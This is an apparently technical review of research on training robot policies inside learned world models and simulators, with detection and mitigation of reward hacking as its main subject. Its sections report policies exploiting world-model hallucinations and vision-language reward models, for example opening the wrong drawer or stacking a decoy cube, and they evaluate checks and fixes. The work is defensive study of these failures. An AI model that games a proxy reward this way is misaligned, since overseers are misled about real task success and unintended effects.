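Building a physics simulator for every real task takes a lot of work, and practising on real robots is slow. A world model can instead learn from recordings of the robot. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adapts a video generator with five billion parameters. The generator receives the first camera image, a few recent images and the robot's next actions, and generates the frames that should follow. The policy chooses its next actions based on those frames, and the cycle repeats. A small classifier estimates the probability of success from the generated frames and gives a reward of 1 when that probability reaches 0.5.

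Errors accumulate because the model's output becomes its next input. A cup that shifts slightly in one predicted frame is in the wrong place in all later ones. A model that generates eight frames at a time needs 64 steps for a 512-frame episode. If each step had a 1% chance of a serious error, such as an object disappearing, 47% of these episodes would contain at least one, compared with 10% of ten-step episodes.

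Improving the policy introduces a second source of error. The world model was trained on recordings of the initial policy, so as the policy's actions change, the model has to predict the results of movements that are rare or absent in those recordings.

Jiang and colleagues call a systematic mismatch between predicted and actual outcomes a hallucination. In one of their examples, the predicted video shows a successful grasp, but the same attempt fails in reality. Improving the classifier cannot fix this kind of false positive, because the video does show a success and even a perfect classifier would reward it.

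Suppose a firm grasp succeeds in 70% of real attempts and the world model predicts this correctly. A loose grasp succeeds in only 20%, but the model shows the object in the gripper 90% of the time. Training in the world model then favours the loose grasp, so predicted success rises from 70% to 90% while real success falls to 20%. Hand-built physics engines also have exploitable errors, but an engineer who finds one can often correct the faulty rule, whereas an error in a world model can't be fixed by correcting a single line of code.

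### Short predictions and fresh recordings

Jiang and colleagues found signs of exploitation in their training curves, which plotted success inside the world model alongside success in LIBERO, the physics simulator that stood in for the real world. Predicted success could keep improving while success in LIBERO lagged behind. Reward hacking produces this pattern, although the curves do not show which prediction errors the policy was exploiting.

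One remedy is to start some predictions partway through an episode. The program gives the model the first image and four consecutive recorded images from shortly before the point where the initial policy usually fails. The model then predicts only the decisive part, such as the moment of contact, so errors have less time to accumulate.

Their other remedy updates the world model once during training. They trained the model on 1,500 recordings of the initial policy, improved the policy inside it, recorded 1,000 attempts by the improved policy, and then trained the model further on all the recordings. VICE similarly added the policy's latest images to a success classifier's negative examples. The table shows average success on two LIBERO suites.

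| Recordings used to train the world model | Some predictions start partway | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 50.0% |
| 1,500 of the initial policy | Yes | 75.8% |
| 2,500 of the initial policy | Yes | 77.5% |
| 1,500 of the initial policy, 1,000 of the improved one | No | 79.7% |
| 1,500 of the initial policy, 1,000 of the improved one | Yes | 82.5% |

The third and fifth rows use the same number of recordings, so the difference of five percentage points comes from which policy produced them. After the update, predicted success also agreed better with success in LIBERO. But most of the gain over imitation was present without the update, so world-model errors reduced the benefit of training without eliminating it.

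Starting from a policy trained on one demonstration per task, the full method, which uses a world model, raised success across all four LIBERO suites from 40.5% to 69.5% with 2,500 attempts per suite. Direct reinforcement learning in LIBERO with the same number of attempts reached only 44.6%.

### Discounting doubtful predictions

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, kept doubtful predictions in the training data but reduced their rewards. They trained a separate network to estimate how unreliable each predicted clip is. To produce its training labels, they gave the world model recorded actions and compared the predicted frames with the recorded ones for appearance, depth, motion and image quality. The network outputs a score H between 0 and 1, with higher values for less reliable clips, and the reward becomes

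(1 − αH) × R

where R is the classifier's reward and α sets the strength of the discount. With α = 1, a success with H = 0.1 earns 0.9, and one with H = 0.8 earns 0.2.

The effect depends on the other attempts in the group. Suppose only two of eight attempts are rewarded, one a reliable success and the other doubtful. The discount changes their advantages from 1.6 each to 2.4 for the reliable success and 0.2 for the doubtful one, so the policy learns mainly from the reliable one. If the doubtful success is the only rewarded attempt, the discount has no effect, because reducing its reward from 1 to 0.2 shrinks the group's standard deviation by the same factor and the advantage stays at about 2.5. The method therefore gives the least protection when real successes are rare.

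On three LIBERO suites, average success rose from 48.7% to 63.7%. Chen and colleagues' version of WoVR, which omitted the world-model update, reached 60.9%. They chose α separately for each suite after comparing results (0.3 for two suites and 1 for the third), which weakens the comparison with WoVR. The paper also reports two figures for the third suite, 61.6% in its results table and 66.2% in its text, and WoVR's 64.0% falls between them.

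Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their reliability labels are a proxy and do not guarantee that a prediction is physically correct. A clip can look sharp and move smoothly but show a grasp succeeding when it would have failed in reality. If the network rates such clips as reliable, the policy can exploit them as before.

### A longer task in four stages

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR+*, compared a world model's predictions with recordings of real attempts to study how prediction errors grow over a task of about 70 seconds. A two-armed robot positions the base of a box, puts a phone in it, turns the lid, passes the lid from one gripper to the other, and closes the box. When the model predicted the whole task from the beginning, it increasingly overestimated how many attempts completed the later stages. Its estimates were closer to the real results when it started from recorded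 images at the beginning of each stage.

They also replayed recorded actions in the model. Objects drifted and disappeared when the replay started at the beginning of the task, but not when it started at the last stage. The overestimates can therefore occur even when no policy has learned to exploit the model. A policy in training could then learn to produce these false successes more often.

Zhou and colleagues trained the stages separately to avoid long predictions, using a different success classifier for each stage. They then tested the whole task on the robot, with 20 trials per policy.

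| Training in the world model | Successes in 20 trials |
|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6 |
| Whole task, reward at the end | 10 |
| Whole task, reward for each stage | 11 |
| Predictions starting before the last stage | 10 |
| Separate stages, practised as often as the policy normally reaches them | 4 |
| Separate stages, practised equally often | 15 |

Short predictions were not enough by themselves. The last two policies used equally short predictions, but the one that practiced the stages at their usual frequencies closed the box in only 4 of the 18 trials that reached the last stage. The one that practiced each stage equally closed it in 15 of 16. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to a lack of practice at the last stage.

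Training by stages also changes the reward, because the policy earns full reward for any result that the current stage's classifier accepts, even one that makes the next stage harder. For example, if the lid handover counts as complete when the right gripper holds the lid the correct way up, the reward doesn't favor a grip that makes closing the box easier. Only the test of the whole task can reveal such a problem, which is one reason to run it without resets, as Zhou and colleagues did.

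Random exploration can also cause prediction errors. Independent random changes to successive joint positions make the arm jitter, which degrades the world model's predictions. WoVR+ applies the same random change to a whole sequence of actions, so the arm moves smoothly in a slightly different direction. In a simulated task with a bottle, this raised the success rate from 79% to 93%, while training with independent changes left it at 77%.

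### A reward for resembling the expert

*VLA-RFT* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) rewards resemblance to a demonstration, whereas the projects described so far reward success. Its world model generates one video from the policy's actions and another from the expert's actions, starting from the same image. The reward is minus the difference between the two videos, measured both pixel by pixel and with a network that estimates how different two images look to people. Because both videos come from the same model, flaws that appear in both largely cancel.

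Average success in LIBERO rose from 86.6% to 91.1% after 400 training steps. Comparing the policy's actions with the expert's, without a world model, added only 1.1 percentage points. Comparing the predicted video with the real recording produced a gain between these two.

This reward would probably have prevented pushcut, because a video of a can sliding across a table does not match one of a can in a gripper. The reward therefore discourages new solutions as well as shortcuts, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the expert data limits the policy. A predicted success also earns little reward unless it looks like the demonstration. World-model errors can still mislead training. If the model shows the object in the gripper after a missed grasp, the false video closely resembles the expert's and earns a high reward.

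Rewarding a policy for resembling the expert has its own weakness, because small differences in the image can matter a lot. Placing a cup just off the coaster changes few pixels, while moving the arm along a different but harmless route changes many. A policy could therefore get a higher reward for copying the expert's movement and narrowly missing the coaster than for succeeding in a different way.

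### Checks on real robots

Three of the projects tested policies on real robots after training them in a world model.

| Source | Test | Trials per task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Franka arm, three tasks | 30 | 51.1% | 80.0% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Piper arm, three tasks | 30 | 15.5% | 28.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | G1 robot, two tasks | 20 | 67.5% | 80.0% |
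| Zhou and colleagues | ARX-5 arms, six tasks | 20 | 39.2% | 55.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues | ARX-5 arms, phone packing | 20 | 30% | 75% |

These trials support the claim that practice in predicted video can improve real performance, but they are weaker evidence for particular remedies. On the G1 robot, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 trials and WoVR in 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jiang and colleagues' training curves and their separate tests of the two remedies come from LIBERO, a simulator that their paper calls the real environment. VLA-RFT's success rates also come from LIBERO. The overestimates in the phone task are stronger evidence about real robots, because Zhou and colleagues measured them against real recordings.

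Zhou and colleagues also compared success rates in their world model with success rates on the robot, using two policies on each of three tasks and 120 attempts in each setting. The correlation was 0.97. There were only six pairs of success rates, so much of the correlation could reflect differences in difficulty between the tasks. A world model that reproduced only those differences would also show a high correlation. As with any proxy, a high correlation before training does not guarantee one afterwards.

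When the researchers did not limit the number of attempts, direct training in a physics simulator had a slightly higher success rate than WoVR+, which used a world model and needed fewer attempts. Direct training reached 99% on RoboTwin's bell-pressing task, compared with 92% for WoVR+, and 95% on the bottle task, compared with 93%.

The success criteria in the real-robot trials mostly describe the final state. In WoVR+, a test tube counts as transferred once it is in the target rack, and a fallen bottle counts as righted if it stays upright. An attempt would still meet the test-tube criterion if the arm knocked another tube out of the rack on its way.

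## Simulation tests for reward hacking, 2025–2026

Tests for reward hacking in robot policies compare the training reward with an independent measure, as AI Safety Gridworlds did in 2017. *CriticHack*, an October 2026 preprint by Luo and colleagues, takes that measure from a simulator, which tracks every object, including those the instruction does not mention. Other recent studies use tests such as counting broken safety rules or rerunning a policy in a second physics engine.

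### Training on one measure and labelling with another

In the main *CriticHack* task, a robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. A reward model such as Robometer receives eight frames of the attempt and the instruction, and its score is the only reward. After training, a separate program reads the drawer positions from the simulator and puts each attempt in one of three classes:

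- **Success:** the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open.
- **Wrong-object failure:** the task fails, and the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further.
- **Other failure:** everything else, usually an attempt that makes little progress.

The control runs use the same initial policy, training algorithm and number of episodes, but their reward is the simulator's record of how far the middle drawer opened. Comparison with these runs helps show whether a rise in wrong-object failures is a side effect of the training algorithm. Luo and colleagues tested every policy on the same 512 random seeds. The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

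| Training reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, with its developers' training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's record of completion (control) | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The control's increase of 1.6 points could be due to chance. Three more runs with Robometer and three more controls brought the total to eight of each. Wrong-object failures rose by 7.4 to 13.5 points in the Robometer runs, while the changes in the controls ranged from −0.4 to +4.1 points. The two ranges do not overlap, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

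The developers' recipe for Robometer stops an attempt once the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related drawer experiment, this threshold would have stopped 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. Liang and colleagues had reported this kind of error in RoboReward.

Most of the new wrong-object failures occurred in attempts that would have failed anyway. Luo and colleagues found this by comparing attempts on the same seed before and after training, using a second initial policy that had earlier been trained on both reward models. Across five runs, 302 failures of other kinds became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures, while only 45 successes became wrong-object failures.

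They also ran policies from the first set of experiments on a real Franka arm, without further training. Each row of the table covers 120 trials.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer 14.2 percentage points more often than the control policies (95% confidence interval about 4 to 25 points). The difference in success rates could easily be due to chance. The wrong-drawer behaviour persisted on a real robot, which is expected because pulling the upper drawer does not depend on errors in the simulated physics.

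### Why the usual checks passed

In the drawer task, the reward model separated successes from failures, and training with it raised the success rate. Engineers often trust a reward model that meets both conditions.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures separation as the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Perfect separation gives 1, and random scores give 0.5. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850 across all failures. It was 0.539, barely better than chance, for successes against wrong-object failures alone, and 0.914 for successes against other failures.

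The overall figure looks good because most failures were easy to recognise. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were others, so the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

A reward model that scored every wrong-object failure above every success would still have an overall AUROC of 0.76 here if it did equally well on the other failures.

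Luo and colleagues rescored stored attempts with different instructions to find out what Robometer's scores depended on. With "pick up the cup", average scores fell to between 0.01 and 0.02. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer still averaged 0.75, and those that had opened only the top drawer averaged 0.60. The scores apparently depended on whether the instruction was to open a drawer, but not on which drawer it named.

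The rising success rate gave no warning either, because the policy was converting low-scoring failures into successes and wrong-object failures at the same time.

### Which outcomes training makes more frequent

Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each attempt's probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Luo and colleagues applied this formula to whole classes of outcomes. The illustrative calculation below gives every attempt in a class the same score, using the initial shares and Robometer's average scores from the drawer task, with β = 0.5.

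| Outcome | Initial share | Score | Share × exp(score/0.5) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 0.619 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 0.478 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 0.985 | 47% |

Each new share is that class's product divided by the sum of the products, 2.08. Wrong-object failures become more common even though they score slightly lower than successes, because they score far above the other failures. When the penalty is strong and the policy changes little, a class's share grows if its average score is above the average over all attempts, which was 0.32 here.

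In this illustration, weakening the penalty makes the problem worse over a wide range of β. At β = 0.1, successes make up 61% and wrong-object failures 37%. Because the two scores are so close, the wrong-object share drops below its initial 14% only when β is less than about 0.02.

Real scores vary within each class, and the highest scores matter most when the penalty is weak. If wrong-object failures get the top scores, training eventually replaces successes with them. This happened in a smaller steering experiment, in which Luo and colleagues froze the policy and trained only a selector to choose among 24 noise sequences. In one run, the average reward across 64 test attempts rose from 0.30 to 0.79, while successes fell from 12 to 4 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. A plot of success against reward would have revealed the problem in this case.

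Luo and colleagues predicted the results of full training by applying the formula to each of the initial policy's 512 attempts, with β chosen to match the reward gain that training had achieved. For Robometer, the predicted increases were 9.7 points for successes and 7.2 points for wrong-object failures. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 points for successes and 10.2 points for wrong-object failures. The formula can only shift probability between behaviours that the initial policy already shows, so it cannot account for new behaviour learned during training.

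### Predictions for stacked cubes

A second task was to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. The initial policy chose between the cubes mainly by their position, so unlike in the first task, a wrong stack took the place of a correct stack rather than an attempt that achieved nothing. Wrong stacks should therefore become more common at the expense of correct ones only if they score higher.

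When the decoy cube was a similar red, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube in the second position, whichever cube that was. Before training, Luo and colleagues made a prediction for each of three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Predicted to increase | Wrong stacks before | Wrong stacks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy second | Yes | 20% | 69% |
| Target second, near-red decoy first | No | 18% | 0% |
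| Target first, near-red or blue decoy second | No | 18% | 0% |

With the blue decoy, the score depended more on which cube the arm stacked than on the cube's position. The policy chose one position for both decoys, and Robometer scored the target's position higher on average across the two colours.

After training on the simulator's record of success, the policy built no wrong stacks in any of the three arrangements. Training on Robometer's reward raised success to 88% in the second arrangement and 84% in the third, so an engineer who tested only those two would have found the reward effective and seen no sign of reward hacking.

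### A check before training

The same reasoning gives a check that engineers can make before they train anything:

1. Run the initial policy once on the evaluation seeds.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the proposed reward.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

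The check took 120 to 512 attempts in these studies, while one training run took 5,040. A simulator can label the attempts automatically. On a real robot, a person can label them from video, which is feasible for a few hundred attempts but laborious for a whole training run. Luo and colleagues also used Robometer to score their videos of the initial policy on the real arm. Wrong-object failures received an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all attempts, so Robometer would have failed the check on real images as well.

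One team tried the check in nine studies, and it was right in all of them. The team made seven of the nine predictions before training. The check predicted an increase five times and no increase four times. The nine results are not fully independent, because they come from the same team and only two tasks, and several share an initial policy.

Step 4 also requires an engineer to judge which attempts compete, since these form the comparison group. In the drawer task the group is all attempts, and in the stacking task it is the correct stacks. Using all attempts in the second stacking arrangement would have raised a false alarm, because wrong stacks averaged 0.52 and all attempts averaged 0.34, yet training eliminated the wrong stacks. The engineer therefore has to know the initial policy's habits, such as choosing cubes by position, before applying the rule.

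A short check can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 500 attempts on average has a 79% chance of not appearing in 120 attempts.

### Putting the other objects back

When the check rejects a reward, training more gently does not solve the problem. With the second initial policy, wrong-object failures had increased by the first checkpoint and kept increasing. Luo and colleagues also considered subtracting the score for an instruction that names the wrong drawer, but this was worse because the difference ranked wrong-object failures above successes.

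Their fix removes the visual evidence that earns a score for failed attempts involving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, the program restores the state at each of the eight reward frames, moves every object that the instruction does not name back to its starting position, and renders the frames again for Robometer to score. If the instruction names the middle drawer but the arm opened only the upper one, the new images show the upper drawer in its starting position and the middle drawer still closed.

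In the drawer task, this lowered the average score of the initial policy's wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Successes still averaged 0.61. The next table gives results per run, with 128 test attempts for stacking in the first arrangement and 512 for the drawer task.

| Training reward | Correct stacks | Wrong stacks | Drawer successes | Wrong drawers |
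|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 24 | 26 | 88 | 72 |
| Other objects put back | 102–106 | 0 | 159–162 | 72–92 |
| Frames rendered again without moving anything | 1–29 | 47–91 | 145 | 133 |
| Zero if another object moved over 1 mm | – | – | 25 | 29 |

The third row is a control for the rendering itself, and it shows that a second rendering does not help unless the program also puts the objects back. The last row tests a simpler rule, which cancels the reward whenever an unnamed object has moved. That rule failed because another drawer had also moved by more than a millimetre in 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, so nearly all of them lost their reward.

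Policies trained with the repaired reward also did better on the real arm, opening the wrong drawer in 10.8% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies. Both sets of policies succeeded about equally often. Luo and colleagues did not need to re-render anything on the robot because the policies had finished training.

The repair requires a simulator during training and a list of the objects named in each instruction. It also hides side effects from the reward model. If an arm knocks over a salt cellar while placing a cup, the new frames show the salt cellar upright. Designers who care about such damage would have to measure it separately.

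Another fix uses labels instead of new images. Luo and colleagues trained a small success classifier on 384 drawer attempts labelled by the simulator, and multiplied its output by Robometer's score. Starting from the second initial policy, this raised success by 15.5 points without increasing wrong-object failures. The classifier alone did as well, so the gain came from the labels, not from combining the two models.

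### Failures nobody has named

*CriticHack* tests policies trained only for its two simulated tasks, not large vision-language-action models. The robot trials cover only the drawer task. No independent replication is known.

The method also finds only the kinds of failure that someone has thought to name. If a policy sometimes blocked the camera and received a high score for it, the program would count those attempts as "other failures". If they were rare, the low scores of the other attempts in that class would keep its average low, and the high scores would go unnoticed.

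Watching the highest-scoring attempts, regardless of their label, could reveal such a class of failures. Of the 20,992 attempts in the study of the second initial policy, the 16 that Robometer scored highest included 13 wrong-object failures. Someone watching those 16 videos would have noticed these failures within minutes, even without having heard of them before.

### Following both measures through training

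Engineers can also test saved versions of a policy at intervals and plot the reward beside an independent measure. Luo and colleagues did this for the second initial policy, averaging five Robometer runs. The table shows the changes from the start, in percentage points.

| Training rounds | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| 20 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| 30 | +6.2 | +2.7 |
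| 40 | +8.4 | +3.8 |

Success rose throughout these runs, so the usual warning sign never appeared. Stopping early would have reduced both wrong-object failures and successes. The plot is useful only if it includes the failure being studied, which here means a separate curve for wrong-object failures.

A plot of reward and success also cannot reveal errors in the simulator if both are measured there. If a simulated drawer opens too easily, for example, both may rise. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring success in a physics simulator as well as in their world model.

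### Broken rules in successful attempts

Some reward hacking occurs in attempts that succeed. In the drawer task, an attempt counts as a success even if the arm opens the upper drawer before the middle one. The share of such attempts rose by 5.1 points with Robometer and by 3.7 points with the control reward.

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added safety rules to existing simulated tasks without changing the tasks or their success tests. The rules cover eight kinds of event. For example, contact force must stay below 200 newtons, objects that are not part of the task must not move more than 5 mm, and a held object must not tilt more than 15 degrees. A program applies each rule only where it makes sense, so the tilt limit does not apply to putting a bottle in a wine rack.

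On LIBERO, 15 of the 18 policies tested succeeded in more than 90% of attempts, but each of these 15 broke at least one rule in 18% to 28% of attempts. In RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of successful attempts included a rule violation.

These figures do not measure reward hacking. Most of the LIBERO policies had learned by imitation, so they may have copied rough handling from their demonstrations. The two trained by reinforcement learning broke rules in 23.6% and 21.8% of attempts, within the range for the others. Fan and colleagues did not compare these two with the policies they had been before that training. On one kitchen task, every successful attempt by every policy broke a rule, which suggests that the task may require breaking one.

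To test for reward hacking, engineers would have to count violations before and after training and compare the change with a control, as *CriticHack* does. If violations rose only when the policy was trained on the proxy reward, that would suggest the reward caused the increase.

The count also depends on the limits and the simulated physics. Halving the force limit considerably changed how the policies ranked on safety, while other moderate changes had less effect. In LIBERO, forces above the limit typically lasted only one control step. Fan and colleagues warn that MuJoCo, the physics engine in these tests, smooths such brief impacts, so the measured forces are partly a product of the engine. The rules do not cover spilled liquid or distance to people, and an attempt that causes only unlisted harm counts as safe.

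The rules can also be used in training. Fan and colleagues collected 607 pairs of successful attempts and trained a policy on them. Both attempts in a pair started from the same state, but one was safe and the other unsafe, and the policy was trained to prefer the safe one. Averaged over three training runs, the share of attempts without a violation rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while success fell slightly from 99.5% to 98.7%. The policy could not have learned this preference from a success signal, because both attempts in each pair succeed. But once a policy trains on the rules, they become a proxy too, and engineers need another measure of safety to check the result.

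### A second physics engine

A behaviour that depends on an error in one physics engine may fail in another. In *PolySim* (2025), Lei, Zhou and colleagues trained humanoid robots to imitate human movements and tested them in MuJoCo, an engine not used in training. Training in three other simulators at once raised the success rate in MuJoCo by 52.8% compared with training in only one of them, IsaacSim. They attribute the difference to the assumptions built into each engine, which remain the same when engineers vary only friction or mass.

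A drop in performance in a second simulator is a reason to watch the robot, but it does not prove that the policy exploited the first simulator, because the settings may differ. *SKooP* (2026) describes moving policies for a legged robot from Isaac Gym to MuJoCo. Isaac Gym by default gives the motors' spinning parts no inertia, and the same setting in MuJoCo makes the robot fail. When the researchers used a small positive inertia in MuJoCo, none of the reported runs failed, although the robot followed turning commands less accurately than in Isaac Gym.

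Random variation between runs can also look like a difference between simulators. In *PhySA* (2026), a study of humanoid walking, a single run in MuJoCo reduced joint acceleration by 59.5%, but three repeat runs in MuJoCo averaged a reduction of only 7.2%, which was not statistically significant. Three runs in a second simulator, Isaac, averaged a reduction of 2.2%. Without the repeat runs in MuJoCo, the gap between 59.5% and 2.2% could be mistaken for evidence that the first policy had exploited MuJoCo.

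A test may also leave out the physics most likely to contain an exploit. *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026) moved a mug-grasping policy from the PhysX physics engine to Newton without retraining it. The test simplified the shapes of the gripper pads and the mug's handle and used a standard lifting motion after contact. It therefore checked how the arm approached and touched the handle, but not whether the original grasp would have held the mug in both engines.

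A narrower test is to keep the same engine and change one setting. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) built SimuGuard, which replays a recorded attempt exactly and can then repeat it with a different setting. They used it to investigate RoboTwin attempts in which a policy placed a can in a basket and the can shot out. PhysX had wrongly calculated that the can overlapped the basket's thin wall by about 2 centimetres, and pushed the two apart in a single 4-millisecond step. In one attempt, this raised the can's speed from 0.2 to 22 metres per second.

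The tool flagged 59 attempts by one policy on five container tasks as having such an error. The researchers replayed each attempt with the same actions but limited how fast the physics engine could push objects apart. Of the 40 attempts that had originally failed, 21 succeeded in the replay, and of the 19 that had succeeded, 10 failed. Some of the original successes were probably luck, since a can thrown into the air may land back in the basket.

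Reinforcement learning in this simulator could reward such lucky throws, but the errors are not evidence that a policy had learned to exploit them, because RoboTwin's own scripted demonstrations failed in the same way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* similarly recommends testing suspected simulator bugs by checking whether a scripted policy can reproduce the impossible behaviour. If it can, the bug does not depend on learning, although a policy may still learn to use it.

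Zhou, Wu and colleagues compared physics engines to help locate the fault. They placed the can in 300 positions inside the basket, with no robot present, and it flew out in 91% of them in PhysX and 5% in MuJoCo. After they corrected the threshold that caused the false overlaps, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts, up from 89. The limit on separation speed was a less suitable fix. Keeping it on for whole attempts cut success on one task from 90% to 50%, because it also changed contacts that the task needed.

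SimuGuard detects objects that suddenly move fast, so it can miss slower errors. In another benchmark, RoboLab, a separate rule flagged objects that kept moving with a gripper after it had opened. The researchers watched 20 of the flagged clips, and in 10 of them the object had stuck to the gripper or passed through it. A policy could exploit these errors without any sudden movement.

Testing in a second engine or changing a setting would not expose the wrong-drawer failure, because the arm does open a drawer and Robometer can reward it for that in any engine. Such tests would not expose flaws in a reward formula either.

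### Changed objects and layouts

Another group of tests keeps the physics the same and changes the scene or the instruction. Two of them, including LIBERO-PRO, extend LIBERO, whose standard tasks always use similar arrangements of objects. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) lists four main kinds of change in LIBERO-PRO: object, position, semantic and task. *Harness VLA* (2026) uses one version in which the objects swap places while the instruction stays the same, and another in which the instruction names a different object or goal in the scene.

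LIBERO-Plus changes the camera angle, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the sensor noise or the layout of objects. As *PAIR* (2026) describes the LIBERO-Plus protocol, policies trained on the standard tasks are tested under these changes without further training.

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) concludes that reported success rates above 90% largely reflect memorised links between training scenes and actions, rather than an understanding of the instructions. This is a serious weakness, but different from reward hacking. A policy that has memorised where the bowl stands does pick up the bowl in the standard layout, and it may have learned entirely by imitation, with no reward to exploit. When the bowl moves, the policy reaches for the old position and fails, and a sound reward gives that attempt a low score.

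Researchers can distinguish the two cases by scoring the failed attempts with the training reward, as they can for goal misgeneralisation. The success rate, which benchmarks usually report, is not enough on its own.

Changing the instruction is particularly useful for finding wrong-object failures, and it does not always require running the robot again. Luo and colleagues scored old videos with new instructions and found that Robometer confused one drawer with another. RoboReward did the same. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, it gave an average score of 4.91 out of 5 to attempts that had opened the middle drawer and 4.83 to attempts that had opened the top drawer.

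Testing in a new scene can also hide reward hacking. Suppose a stacking policy trains with the target cube in the first position and a decoy in the second, and learns always to take the cube in the second position. If engineers then test it only with the cubes swapped, the policy stacks the correct cube and appears to have learned the task. To catch the error, they have to test both arrangements and record which cube the arm picks up. Both tests may still miss exploits that work in every layout, such as blocking the camera's view.
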